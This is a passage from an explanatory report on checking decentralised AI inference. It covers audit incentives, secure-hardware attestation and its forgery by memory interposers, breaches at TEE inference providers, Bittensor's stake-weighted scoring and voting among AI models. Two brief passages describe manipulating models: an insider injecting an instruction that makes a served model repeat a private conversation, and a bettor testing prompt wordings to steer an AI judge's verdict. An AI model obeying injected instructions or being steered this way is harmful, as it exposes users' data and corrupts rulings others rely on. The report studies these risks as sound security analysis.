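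Lin and Zhang's market partly addresses this by using the operator's unpaid earnings as the deposit, so the deposit grows with the number of jobs. A random value determines whether each answer is audited, and it is published only after the operator has delivered that answer. If the market holds payments for seven days and audits catch 90% of cheats, about one audit per machine every three days is enough. That rate is twice the calculated minimum, and it is the same for a machine that handles 200 jobs a day as for one that handles 20,000. The calculation assumes that cheating never saves the operator more than the price of the job, which is reasonable for a host that swaps models to cut costs but not for one that can influence a contract.

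False alarms also limit how well audits can work. Lin and Zhang call the audit's false-alarm rate f and its detection rate d. If honest operators will accept losing at most a share ε of their income to false alarms, a workable audit rate exists only when f/d ≤ ε/γ, where γ is the gain from cheating divided by the price of the job. With γ = 1, ε = 1% and d = 90%, the audit may wrongly flag at most 0.9% of honest answers. A larger deposit doesn't help, because it raises the loss from each false alarm in the same proportion as the penalty for cheating.

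If a one-cent job controls a million-dollar payment, γ is 100 million, and f/d must be below one in ten billion. Tolerances based on measurements of a few kinds of GPU can hardly guarantee that. Exact re-runs and cryptographic proofs are better suited to such jobs, though software faults could cause false alarms with these methods too.

### Who pays for the checking?

Dispute systems face a problem known as the verifier's dilemma. A challenger earns a reward only by finding a false answer, so if deposits deter cheating, challengers find nothing and lose money on checking. Once they stop checking, operators can safely cheat again.

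Conway and colleagues analyse checking as a game. Checking costs C, a successful challenge earns R, and an undetected false answer costs the checker L. A checker breaks even when the operator cheats with probability C/(R + L). If a check costs one cent, the reward is $10 and L is zero, the break-even rate is one false answer in a thousand. If the operator cheats less often than that, a rational checker won't check.

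The operator's deposit does not appear in this expression. A larger deposit makes the operator more cautious at first, but checkers then have less reason to check, and in equilibrium the cheating rate returns to its earlier level. The deposit reduces cheating only if part of it goes to successful challengers, which raises R.

People with their own money at stake have a large L and may check without a reward. A borrower who stands to lose collateral, for example, has a strong reason to re-run the model whose output triggered the sale. But someone who borrowed a few hundred dollars is unlikely to own a suitable GPU or have a deposit ready.

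Conway and colleagues propose an "attention challenge" to keep paid checkers working. The operator first publishes only a hash of the answer combined with the operator's own address. Each checker then hashes the answer with their own address, and if the result is below a set threshold, they must respond or pay a penalty G. Only someone who knows the answer can tell whether they have to respond. If p is the chance of having to respond and C is the cost of checking, then checking is always worthwhile when pG > C.

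In their example, C is $0.001, p is 0.1% and G is $1. pG therefore equals C, so the penalty would have to be slightly higher to satisfy their condition. They estimate the extra cost at $0.002 per request, twice the assumed cost of running the model. The scheme also doesn't show whether a checker ran the model or got the answer from a friend.

*VeriLLM* makes checking part of each machine's normal work and disguises it, so operators cannot tell a check from a customer's request. Lin and Zhang assign audits at random instead of waiting for volunteers, which works only if the auditors do not collude with the operators. In their plan, a single company can at first run the market, judge the audits and release the payments, and later hand these powers to other participants.

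## What does secure hardware prove, and how has it failed?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to hide the prompt from the machine's owner and show which program handled it, at close to normal speed. An operator who produces a cryptographic proof can still read the prompt, and re-running an answer to check it usually reveals the prompt to the checkers as well. But a TEE's evidence is a signature from a chip, and in 2025 researchers forged such signatures with second-hand equipment.

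### The path of one private request

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA all make chips that can run a TEE. Intel's older technology, SGX, protects a single program. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. The processor encrypts the machine's memory, so the owner of the hardware sees only scrambled data. If the small lender moved to a host of this kind, a request would go roughly as follows.

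1. The lender's software asks the host for an attestation and includes a random number, so that the host cannot send an old one.
2. The hardware signs an attestation containing a measurement, which is a fingerprint of the code inside the TEE, and a public key. Only the code inside holds the matching private key.
3. The lender's software checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the measurement with the fingerprint of the published source code. If either check fails, it should not send the prompt.
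4. The software encrypts the loan application with the public key, as the developer guide from the reseller Venice instructs. The reseller can then pass the prompt on without reading it.
5. Inside the TEE, a program called a proxy decrypts the prompt and gives it to the model server, which runs the model on a GPU with its own protection and attestation.
6. The TEE encrypts the answer for the lender and signs it. In *Optimistic TEE-Rollups*, the signature covers hashes of the prompt and the answer, which ties the two together.

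The measurement covers code, but a program may load its weights from a separate file after it starts. The attestation then identifies the model only if the measured program checks that file against a commitment. Other files loaded after the measurement carry a similar risk. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes configuration files that Meta's system read at that stage. An insider could have used them to add malicious code without changing the fingerprint.

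### Why it is fast

*Optimistic TEE-Rollups* assumes that a TEE slows inference by 15 to 20%, a figure taken from NVIDIA's theoretical benchmarks rather than measured in the paper. At that rate, a ten-second answer would take about twelve seconds.

The overhead is low because the model runs only once, on an ordinary GPU with ordinary floating-point arithmetic. The extra work is mostly encryption, and signing an answer takes no longer for a large model than for a small one. Producing a FlashProve proof takes far more computation. Rounding differences between GPUs do not matter because nobody has to reproduce the result.

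Checking this evidence costs more for a smart contract than for a person. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, whose author works at Ritual, reports that a full check of an Intel attestation costs 4 to 5 million gas, nearly twenty times as much as checking a compact Groth16 proof. A direct check of an attestation from Nitro, Amazon's system for isolating programs, costs about 63 million gas, which is more than the late-2025 limit for an entire Ethereum block.

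### Who has to be trusted

Each step of the request depends on somebody's honesty or competence.

- The chip maker designs the protection and certifies the keys that sign attestations.
- Whoever holds the machine has to keep people with tools away from it.
- The developers of the software inside the TEE can read everything that passes through it, and so can anyone who exploits a mistake in their code.
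- Somebody has to compare the measurements with the source code, and read that code, since a fingerprint doesn't show whether a program is safe.

Volunteers often do the last job. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these private-inference services, a 2025 review of dstack, which Phala and NEAR AI both build on. None of the providers he knows offers rewards for finding flaws in it.

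Large cloud companies also make it difficult to check what their protected machines run. Google signs and publishes the firmware that starts its machines but not the source code, so outsiders can confirm that the firmware is Google's without knowing what it does. Microsoft publishes source code for its equivalent, but customers cannot match it to the running program.

### Forged attestations for under $1,000

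In September 2025, an attack called WireTap extracted the signing key from an older Intel server in under 45 minutes. TEE.fail did the same to current servers four weeks later. Both attacks required physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment. *TEE.fail* notes that earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000.

Both attacks use an interposer, a small device that sits between the processor and a memory module and records the encrypted traffic. These server chips encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted text. An attacker can work out the signing key by spotting repetitions while the processor signs something. Intel's earlier chips for personal computers avoided this weakness but could protect only 512 MB of memory, whereas the server design covers up to a terabyte.

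Anyone who has the key can sign whatever they like. TEE.fail describes a forged attestation with nonsensical measurements that passed verification at Intel's highest level of trust. The researchers also passed NVIDIA's check while running work on an unprotected GPU, by presenting an attestation from a different computer. They told SecurityWeek that NVIDIA's scheme relies on the processor's protected virtual machine, so it fails when the processor's TEE does. The lender's software could carry out every check correctly and still send the loan application to an ordinary machine whose owner can read it.

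A newer attack needs even cheaper equipment. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes an interposer costing under $200 that makes a memory module ignore some updates, so the processor keeps using old data. The attacker must already control the server's software but needs only brief access to the hardware. On an up-to-date TDX system, the researchers read a protected machine's memory and replaced the stored measurement, so a machine they controlled could pass as a trusted one.

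Some information can leak without anyone modifying the hardware. AMD's *TDXRay* notice describes a tool that runs on the host computer and traces which parts of memory a TDX machine uses. AMD considers this a known kind of leak and advises developers to write software whose memory use does not depend on secrets.

The chip makers do not plan to release fixes for the physical attacks. Intel (*TEE.fail*, 2025) and AMD (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025) both say their products are not meant to withstand them. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a software update cannot change the encryption in existing processors. Schneier (*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025) objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model" this hardware is supposed to address. He has a point, because vendors sell TEEs as protection from the company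 that owns the machine, which has physical access to it.

The Hacker News (2025) reported in October that there was no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory. This is only mildly reassuring, because a forged attestation is designed to look genuine.

### Guarded buildings and open networks

In a large data centre, an attacker would have to get an interposer past guards and biometric locks, fit it to a running server and retrieve the results, and several people would probably notice. In a permissionless network, the attacker can buy a server, take it home and join. The network then sends other people's secrets to a machine that the attacker can take apart unsupervised.

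The WireTap team used a forged attestation to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain for confidential smart contracts, and received the secret seed that its nodes share. Chuang and colleagues extracted a node's key directly from its TEE and used it to obtain Secret's master key, which decrypts confidential data across the whole network.

The WireTap paper advised networks not to admit arbitrary machines as trusted nodes. According to the Ritual author, every network that published a response to the two attacks already restricted entry or began to. Phala also dropped SGX in favour of TDX and NVIDIA's protection, but TEE.fail defeats both replacements. In its reply to TEE.fail, Secret Network said no data or funds were at risk. It runs the servers for its AI products itself, in certified data centres where it considers physical access effectively impossible. That may well be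 true, but customers must then trust one company and its data centre operators, much as they would with a centralised host.

Darkbloom's home Macs lack the hardware memory encryption of a server TEE, so they rely on Apple's operating system to stop their owners from reading customers' prompts. The Ritual author thinks this protection is about as strong as the boundary that shields a well-secured container, a kind of isolated program, from the computer it runs on.

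### More operators, stronger integrity, weaker privacy

Adding operators improves integrity but weakens privacy. When ten operators run the same job, one honest operator whose answer differs is enough to reveal a problem, but if they all hold the same secret, any dishonest one can leak it.

Suppose each of ten operators has a 1% chance of being dishonest, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are dishonest, leaving nobody to expose a false answer, is 0.01¹⁰, or one in 10²⁰. The chance that at least one leaks the secret is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. With a hundred operators, the chance of a leak rises to 63%.

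A network can limit the damage by sending each prompt to only one machine, but it then has no second answer to compare. It can also use secure multi-party computation, which splits the data so that no machine holds all of it. The machines must then exchange messages throughout the calculation, which adds delay and traffic. This would be hard to use for chat, since a language model split across home connections already generates only a few tokens a second.

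### Vouching for the building

An ordinary attestation shows what kind of chip signed it but not where the chip is. Intel has proposed a remedy called Platform Ownership Endorsement. Each processor has an identity number that appears in its attestations, and the company holding the machine signs a statement that it has custody of that processor. Clients check the signatures on both the attestation and the statement. If a key may have leaked, the company can reset the processor, which gives it a new number and makes the old statement useless.

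As of Ritual's market review in the first half of 2026, Intel had published the specification but not the tools, and AMD had announced nothing similar. Microsoft's Azure cloud already signed custody statements in its own format. Google's standard TDX machines came with none, so an attestation from Google's data centre looked the same as one from a TDX machine anywhere else running Google's published firmware. Amazon's signature covers Nitro, which does not encrypt memory, so it offers no protection against an Amazon insider with physical access.

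Phala, Secret, NEAR AI and other projects have set up an alternative, Proof of Cloud, in which human witnesses confirm that a machine is under a given provider's control. The witnesses have to check each processor individually, which is slow, and in the first half of 2026 the project's public registry had no searchable interface. Secret Network also admits machines hosted on Azure without manual approval because it accepts Microsoft's signature as the endorsement, while other machines need a place on an approved list or a vote. It therefore relies on one of the largest cloud companies to decide which Azure machines are genuine.

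One reader asked the Ritual author whether the post meant that TEEs don't work and everyone should trust Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The author replied that guarded buildings close the gap the interposer attacks exposed, and that custody statements would let many other hosting companies offer the same assurance. The author accepts that these measures do not stop governments. A US national security letter can demand records and forbid the cloud company to tell its customer. With the company's help and signing keys from the chip maker, an agency might bypass the TEE, though the author calls part of this scenario speculative. Spreading machines across countries does not solve the problem if every machine holds the same secret.

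Open hardware that destroys its key when someone tampers with it would remove the need for a trusted building. Researchers are developing it, but the Ritual author expects the work to take years.

### Failures in service

Attackers broke into live TEE services in 2026 without using an interposer. On 31 May, an attacker began changing other customers' protected machines through Phala's API. Several parts of the API looked up a machine by its ID without checking whether the requester owned it. The attacker replaced the machines' start-up scripts with one that copied passwords and keys to an outside server. Memory encryption did not protect these secrets because the script ran inside the TEE, where they are readable.

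Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) counts about 100 affected machines and traces the failure to software outside the TEE. It finds no fault in the hardware or the attestations. An AI coding assistant had helped write the faulty code, and neither tests nor human review caught the missing ownership check. The attack lasted about a day, and a customer noticed it before Phala did. Phala fixed the flaw within an hour of the customer's report, undid the changes and told customers to replace every exposed secret. Its tests now reject code that omits the ownership check, but alerts for this kind of misuse were only planned when it published the post-mortem.

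The flaw did not affect machines that receive their keys under rules in a smart contract, because the faulty part of the API could not reach them. This is modest evidence for on-chain key management, although an ordinary ownership check would have protected the other machines too.

In Phala's November breach, one of the three behind the Dragos findings, the protection was not in use. Miller reports that the affected server was running in a developer bypass mode and that the attacker got in through Phala's monitoring dashboard, which the TEE did not cover. He argues that the TEE should have stopped the theft if used properly. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had previously reported that Phala's live traffic was passing through software left in bypass mode. Phala has published a preliminary and a detailed incident report. OpenRouter now requires assurances and validation before it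 restores the zero-retention label to any endpoint that lost it.

NEAR AI was using a TEE, but the software inside it failed. Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker ran malicious code in SGLang, the open-source program that NEAR AI uses to serve models. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the attacker could have watched requests on the affected server on 8 November, including confidential ones. The attacker also downloaded account details for about 100 users and data from 18 AI agents that were running outside any TEE.

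NEAR AI blames a vulnerability in SGLang, which it has fixed on its own servers and reported to the project. It also replaced its credentials and promised to examine the software inside the TEE as strictly as the TEE itself. Miller assigns more of the blame to NEAR AI. SGLang's administrative controls are supposed to have a password, but NEAR AI never set one, and a bug in its own proxy let an outside request reach them. Volunteers at teemoon, which makes an app for the service, noticed the missing password in August and published their finding, but they missed the proxy bug and did not notice that one of the controls could run code. Throughout, the attestation correctly identified the program that was running, but that program was vulnerable.

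The flaw reported at Venice is in the design of the encryption. The client encrypts its prompt with the TEE's key and also sends a key of its own, which the TEE uses to encrypt the answer. According to Miller, the client's key travels outside the encrypted part of the message, and Venice's server rewrites the line containing it on every request. KTibow, the researcher who reported the flaw, found that an insider, or anyone who broke into Venice's servers, could substitute another key and read the answer. They could also add an instruction to repeat the whole conversation, which would expose the prompt.

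This is a software failure that leaves the hardware intact. KTibow showed what an insider could do, not that anyone had done it. Even so, the finding contradicts NEAR AI, which designed the format and tells users of its joint service with Venice that neither company can see their requests. Four volunteer reviews of the same code since March, one of them by Miller, had missed the problem. Publishing code lets outsiders find such flaws, but the lender cannot assume that they have.

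### Two versions of one ledger

A TEE can also give out-of-date answers even when its code, signature and hardware are all genuine. Suppose a protected program records that a borrower owes $100 and saves the record to disk in encrypted form. When the borrower repays, the program saves a new encrypted record showing zero debt. The operator then restarts the program and gives it the old file. The program can decrypt that file but cannot detect that a newer one exists, so it signs a statement that the borrower still owes $100.

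*The Forking Way* (Wilde, Gruel and colleagues, 2024) calls this a rollback. The operator can also clone the program by running two copies and telling only one of them about the payment. SGX cannot distinguish two copies of the same program on the same machine, so the operator can choose which copy answers each question. Both methods are forking attacks because they create conflicting versions of one history.

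Wilde and colleagues examined 29 designs that combine TEEs with blockchains and demonstrated cloning attacks on three working systems. On Phala and Secret Network, an operator could answer a customer's query from a copy of the contract with different or outdated records. On Ten, an operator could start many copies to increase the chance of being chosen to propose the next batch of transactions. Ruhr University Bochum, where most of the team works, later reported that one of the three projects had fixed the vulnerability and the other two were still working on fixes.

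A blockchain can prevent forks if the protected program reads its records from the chain in order, and a chain with firm finality does this best. But the program can then run no faster than the chain, which may be acceptable for a register of debts but not for generating text. The other defences also have drawbacks. For example, a program that keeps no records cannot be rolled back, but it can only do tasks that need no memory of earlier requests.

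Most model servers fit that description, since they can process each prompt separately. Cloning still matters if the model's output is partly random, because an operator can send the same prompt to several copies and pass on whichever signed answer the operator prefers. As with Sable's proofs, the remedy is a random seed that the operator cannot choose.

### Adding challenges and proofs

*Optimistic TEE-Rollups* tries to keep the speed of a TEE without relying entirely on the chip maker. The user gets a signed answer at once and can treat it as provisional. During a challenge window, anyone who re-runs the model and gets a different result can open a dispute like the ones in opML. The network also requires the operator to produce zero-knowledge proofs for randomly selected answers. An operator with a stolen signing key could forge an attestation but would still risk losing a deposit if the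 answer was false.

The paper reports a delay of about half a second for the provisional answer and an average of 0.8 seconds with a 1% spot-check rate. These figures come from simulated hardware, and all six authors work at DGrid AI, so they were assessing their own design.

They are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. By the paper's figures, proving an answer from a model with seven billion weights takes over 1,200 seconds. Its formula for the average delay multiplies that time by the share of answers checked, so checking 1% adds over 12 seconds. The average could fall to 0.8 seconds if each check covered only one answer from a batch of about 40, which the paper's algorithm allows. But each answer would then have only a 1 in 4,000 chance of being checked. If nobody else re-ran the answers, deterring a false answer worth $1 million would take a deposit of about $4 billion.

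Faster proofs make the idea more plausible than it was in 2025. At Sable's speed, checking 1% of answers would add less than a second on average, even if each answer were 4,096 tokens long. The estimated cost of seven cents a query needs more revision, because it allows only 40,000 gas for checking the TEE's signature, about a hundredth of what a full Intel attestation requires. At the paper's prices, the full check would cost more than $2. A network could save most of this by checking the attestation once and then accepting signatures that are cheaper to check, from a key that the attestation covers.

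The challenge system also conflicts with the promise of privacy, as it does in opML. According to the paper, most disputes should reveal only intermediate numbers from the model, but a challenger needs the prompt to check the answer in the first place. For a confidential loan application, the lender might therefore be the only possible challenger. Challenges and spot-checks also can't detect an operator who has broken the TEE to read prompts but still returns correct answers, because they only catch false answers.

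## Do deposits and votes make a network report good answers?

Proofs, re-runs and secure hardware check how a machine produced an answer. Bittensor instead pays validators to score the answers, and gives the most influence to those with the most money staked. Scoring could in principle reward accuracy, which the other methods don't check. But validators often have no correct answer to compare against, so Bittensor pays them for agreeing with one another, which they can do even when the answer they agree on is wrong.

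### How Bittensor turns scores into pay

Bittensor is a collection of subnets, each a market for one kind of work, such as answering prompts or storing data. A subnet's owner writes the rules, miners do the work and validators score it. Other coin holders can increase a validator's influence by delegating their stake to it. The blockchain combines each subnet's scores about every 72 minutes, using the rules in Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus*.

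1. Each validator divides a total weight of 1 among the miners, according to how useful their work was.
2. For each miner, the chain finds the highest weight that validators with at least half the stake support, meaning that they gave the miner that much or more. This is the consensus weight.
3. The chain cuts any higher weight down to the consensus weight and leaves lower ones alone.
4. It multiplies each remaining weight by the validator's share of the stake and adds up the results for each miner. Miners share their part of the newly issued coins in proportion to these totals.
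5. Validators earn through bonds, which are running records of how much of each miner's support came from each validator. By default, the part of a weight that the chain cut in step 3 earns nothing.

Miner j's total is R_j = Σ S_i × min(W_ij, W̄_j), where S_i is validator i's share of the stake, W_ij is the weight that validator gives miner j, and W̄_j is the consensus weight.

Suppose validators A, B and C hold 60%, 30% and 10% of the stake, and there are two miners, one good and one poor. A and C give them accurate weights of 0.9 and 0.1. B secretly owns the poor miner, so it gives that miner a weight of 1 and the good miner 0. Validators with only 30% of the stake gave the poor miner more than 0.1, so the chain cuts B's weight for it to 0.1. The good miner's total is then 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 and the poor miner's is 0.1, which gives the good miner 86% of the pay. A stake-weighted average without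 the cut would have given the good miner 63%.

Suppose B and C score accurately, but A mistakenly gives the good miner 0.2 and the poor one 0.8. B and C together hold only 40% of the stake, so they cannot raise the good miner's consensus weight above 0.2, and the chain cuts their scores for it from 0.9 to 0.2. The good miner's total is therefore 0.2, while the poor miner's is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52. The good miner gets 28% of the pay, but would have received 48% without this cut. The rule that limits a dishonest minority thus also increases the effect of a majority holder's mistake, and it reduces B and C's pay even though they scored accurately.

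| Scores | Good miner's share of miners' pay | Validators' pay to A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone scores accurately | 90% | 60%, 30%, 10% |
| B gives everything to its own poor miner | 86% | 82%, 4%, 14% |
| A mistakenly scores the miners 0.2 and 0.8 | 28% | 83%, 13%, 4% |
| A gives everything to its own poor miner | 0% | 94%, 5%, 2% |

The validators' figures are rounded and assume the scores have stayed the same long enough for the bonds to settle. In the last row, A also collects all the miners' pay. The calculation does not distinguish fraud from an honest mistake.

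An attacker who starts with less than half the stake can still gain a majority, because rewards add to stake over time. Bittensor simulated networks of 512 participants in which honest validators' scores varied by different amounts. At the upper end of the variation Bittensor usually observes, a group with 40% of the stake whose miners do 30% of the useful work can eventually gain a majority. Raising the support needed in step 2 from 50% to 60% would not help, because honest validators with less than 60% of the stake would then have no protection. According to Bittensor's *kappa*, subnet owners cannot change this threshold.

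### What changed in 2026

A version called Yuma3 became the default for new subnets in April, according to TAO Daily's *Bittensor’s Spec 401 Upgrade Removes Friction for New Subnet Builders*. It gives each bond its own rate of adjustment. Yuma3 changes how much validators earn in the example, but a validator with 60% of the stake still sets every consensus weight.

Until October, every subnet gave 41% of its new coins to miners, 41% to validators and 18% to the owner. Bittensor's *Releases* explains that owners can now choose the split once a week, with at least 33% for miners, at most 50% for validators and at most 33% for themselves. The split also affects security. In Bittensor's simulations, when validators and miners received equal amounts, honest miners had to supply 73% of the useful work to protect an honest 60% share of the stake. This rose to 78% when validators received only a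 quarter of the combined amount.

Bittensor also lists an upcoming option called "Null Consensus", in which the validator with the most stake determines miners' pay. If it works as the short description suggests, that validator could decide which miners earn anything, even with far less than half the stake.

Since July, the share of new coins each subnet receives to distribute has followed the average price of its own token. Bittensor's *The V440 Upgrade* (2026) acknowledged that a subnet nobody uses was still collecting new coins, and introduced a threshold that sharply reduces payments to low-priced subnets. A high token price may reflect useful work or speculation.

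### How few wallets hold the stake

In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) measured how concentrated the network was. They analysed 6.7 million daily records from March 2023 to 12 February 2025, covering 121,567 wallets in all 64 active subnets. Both work at FLock.io, another decentralised AI company.

In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake and collected 24% of the rewards. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held a majority of the stake. Counting every wallet exaggerates the inequality somewhat, because most belong to miners, whose pay does not depend on their own stake. Among validators alone, the top 1% held 66% of the stake in the median subnet.

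Lui and Sun also calculated the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all holders' shares. The median for stake was 0.089, about what 11 equal holders would produce. The US antitrust thresholds they cite would class a market with that score as unconcentrated. But six of 11 equal holders could together determine every score in the subnet, and there may be fewer owners than wallets, since one person can have several.

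These figures show how many wallets would have to cooperate, but not how much a takeover would cost. An outsider would have to buy the stake or persuade its owners, who would lose heavily if the attack destroyed the coin's value. Lui and Sun propose capping the stake counted for each wallet at the 88th percentile, which would raise the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. But large holders could get around the cap by splitting their stake among many wallets.

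Lui and Sun's best-known conclusion, that Bittensor rewards stake much more than quality, has weaker support. Validators' stake and rewards had a correlation of 0.80 to 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match, but this is expected because the formula sets validators' rewards partly by stake. For miners the correlation was 0.50 to 0.80. Miners' rewards can build up as stake, so some of that correlation may come from higher rewards increasing stake rather than the reverse.

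They measured quality by the network's "trust" score, which had a correlation of only 0.10 to 0.30 with miners' rewards. In Bittensor's documentation, a miner's trust is the fraction of its weight that remains after step 3. A bad miner to whom every validator gives the same low weight would therefore have perfect trust. The weak correlation shows that trust is a poor predictor of rewards, but it is little evidence about whether good work is rewarded. Finding that out would require an independent test of the miners' output.

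Lui and Sun's data stop the day before a major redesign of the network's economics, so the concentration may have changed. Across the whole network, nearly half of all TAO, Bittensor's main coin, was staked on the central "root" network in July 2026, according to Bittensor's release notes. The stake of one validator, a company also called Yuma, passed 800,000 TAO in June (TAO Daily's *Yuma Weighs In on Root Reborn’s Design*) and $200 million in September (Disrupts' *Yuma hits $200m staked on Bittensor as AI-crypto rails draw enterprise*). The $200 million is about 7% of the $2.9 billion market value given earlier, though the company manages much of it for other people.

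A challenger can now also take over a subnet by locking up its tokens. A lock gains "conviction" over time, reaching 63% of its full value after about 43 days (Arbos, *The V431 Upgrade*, 2026). For a subnet more than a year old, the takeover threshold was initially 10% of its tokens, counting everyone's locks together. An accounting change in August made takeovers cheaper, so Bittensor's *Conviction Normalization* (2026) raised the threshold to 18% and required a single key to reach it. If conviction grew at July's rate, a challenger who locked 20% of the eligible tokens would reach the threshold in about 99 days, and would then need more conviction than any rival, including the current owner. The winner receives the owner's income and can rewrite the scoring rules.

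### The dispute over the founder's power

Covenant AI, which had trained a model with 72 billion weights on Bittensor, left the network on 9 April 2026. Its founder, Sam Dare, called the network's governance "decentralization theatre" and accused co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling it. In The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Dare alleges that Steeves stopped payments to Covenant's subnets, removed its moderation rights, deprecated its infrastructure and sold tokens to pressure the company. Bittensor's token, TAO, fell 15% in two hours. Covenant sold 37,000 TAO, worth about $10.2 million, according to Yellow's *Bittensor's Most Powerful Builder Just Quit*.

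Steeves replied the next day that he had no power to suspend payments. He said he had sold some of his tokens in Covenant's subnets because the subnets were not running, and that this lowered their income just as anyone else's sales would. The sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted temporarily preventing Dare from deleting posts he described as honest criticism. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) notes that he did not answer the claim that he controls the three keys that authorise upgrades.

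Both accounts of the payments could be partly true, since a large holder can reduce a subnet's income just by selling the subnet's token. Bittensor's *Governance* settles part of the wider argument by confirming that three keys belonging to the Opentensor Foundation authorise changes to the protocol, and that coin holders have no vote on the chain. It does not show whether Steeves controls the people who hold the keys. In May he promised a new system for the summer, with review by up to 32 large validators and subnet owners, but in August Bittensor's *Governance Plan* still described it as not yet deployed.

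### Copied scores and collusion

Checking miners' work costs money, but validators' scores are public. A validator can copy the latest consensus, match the majority and earn nearly as much as one who did the work. Copying also makes mistakes harder to correct, because a copied wrong score looks like independent confirmation.

Bittensor's *Commit Reveal* describes a way to deter validators from copying each other's scores. Scores stay encrypted for a set time, and nobody can decrypt them early, not even the validator who submitted them. The chain then reveals them automatically. A copier therefore has to use old scores, which may no longer match the new consensus. In an earlier version, validators revealed their own scores, and could see everyone else's before deciding whether to do so.

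The feature is off by default, and it fails when miners' performance is stable because last week's scores are still accurate. Bittensor advises owners to demand constant improvement from miners so that the rankings keep changing. That suits a research contest better than a customer like the small lender, who wants reliable service every day. Encryption doesn't prevent collusion either, since validators can agree on their scores in private. The defences against collusion are the cuts in step 3 and the loss of pay in step 5, which work only if honest validators hold most of the stake.

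### Asking several models

Other networks put the question to several AI models and accept the majority's answer. Mira, for example, breaks a text into separate claims and has different models judge each one. The appeal is easy to see with three models that are each wrong 10% of the time on yes/no questions. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two models are wrong or all three are:

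3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%.

With 15 such models, the majority would be wrong about once in 30,000 questions.

Language models' errors are correlated, perhaps because the models learn from much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 2,485 pairs of models on HELM, a set of standard tests. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The rate was higher for more accurate models and for models from the same company. Both models gave the same wrong answer on about 24% of the questions that at least one of them got wrong.

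The 24% figure can be used to estimate roughly how shared errors affect the vote. Suppose the three models share a misconception on 3.4% of questions and make independent errors on the rest, so that each is still wrong 10% of the time overall. Any two of them share a wrong answer on 24% of the questions that at least one gets wrong, as in the HELM data. The majority is then wrong 4.7% of the time, compared with 2.8% if all errors were independent. That is still better than a single model's 10%, but adding more models that share the misconception cannot bring the error below 3.4%.

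Larger groups have failed in this way on real tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models got wrong. If each model had independently missed half the questions, the chance of even one such question would have been about one in 11 million. On one question, all 37 chose the same wrong answer out of nine.

Voting did worse in a test on Colombian law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the votes didn't show which one. The comparison is slightly unfair to voting because a user may not know beforehand which model is best, but a user who does know would do better to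 use that model alone.

A network that pays operators to match the majority could make their models' answers more correlated. If the operators all save money by running the same cheap model, three matching votes are no better evidence than one that an answer is correct.

### Disputed facts and token votes

Polymarket, where people bet on real events, uses a stake-weighted vote to settle contested facts when large sums depend on the result. The vote runs through UMA, an oracle (a service that supplies smart contracts with outside information). Someone proposes an outcome, and anyone can challenge it. If challenges persist, holders of UMA's token vote, and those who vote against the final result lose part of their stake. *‘This Isn’t Decentralized,’ Says Polymarket Power User as Zelenskyy’s Suit Controversy Unfolds* explains that this penalty encourages people to vote for the answer they expect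 to win.

In 2025, Polymarket ran a $7 million market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal proposed by Donald Trump. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* reports that the market paid out on "yes" although there was no agreement, after one of the five largest UMA stakers, with about 1.3 million tokens, voted heavily for that outcome. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against users' expectations but gave no refunds.

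The Wall Street Journal analysed the voting records in May 2026 and found that at least 60% of active UMA voters had links to Polymarket accounts, and that in about one dispute in five, at least one voter had bet on the outcome (Chepkova, 2026, *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*). The Defiant also reports that the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes in most disputed markets. As in the earlier deposit calculation, a voter with a large enough bet can profit from a false ruling even after losing some stake.

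CryptoRank reports a separate analysis of 6,400 voting addresses, which found that nine wallets held half the voting power and were almost always on the winning side. This doesn't prove manipulation, since voters could win that often either by being well informed or by having enough votes to decide the result. The voting record doesn't show which, and that is a serious weakness in a system meant to establish facts. The system is also handling more disputes. Outlook Money counted 230 disputed contracts, with over $1 billion in trading volume, in April 2026, compared with 79 contracts six months earlier.

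UMA has responded partly with a newer "managed" oracle. According to the security company OpenZeppelin, it can restrict who proposes outcomes and who settles them. These restrictions keep out some bad proposals, but users have to trust whoever sets them.

### Judge: an evaluation anyone can repeat

Gensyn's Judge replaces the voters with one AI model that the parties agree on in advance. The model evaluates the evidence and gives a verdict, which anyone can challenge (BlockEden.xyz, 2026). Gensyn's *Introducing Judge* explains that the system combines the company's reproducible software with Verde, its dispute procedure. Because the same model and inputs must give the same verdict, a false report is easier to expose than on Bittensor, where a validator can defend a strange score as a matter of opinion.

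Bettors cannot change a Judge verdict by buying more tokens, but they might be able to change it by choosing the evidence. Anyone can run the model and get the same result from the same prompt, so a bettor could privately test different wordings until one produced the ruling they wanted, then try to get that wording into the official prompt. A bias in the model would also affect every case it judges, with no second opinion to correct it.

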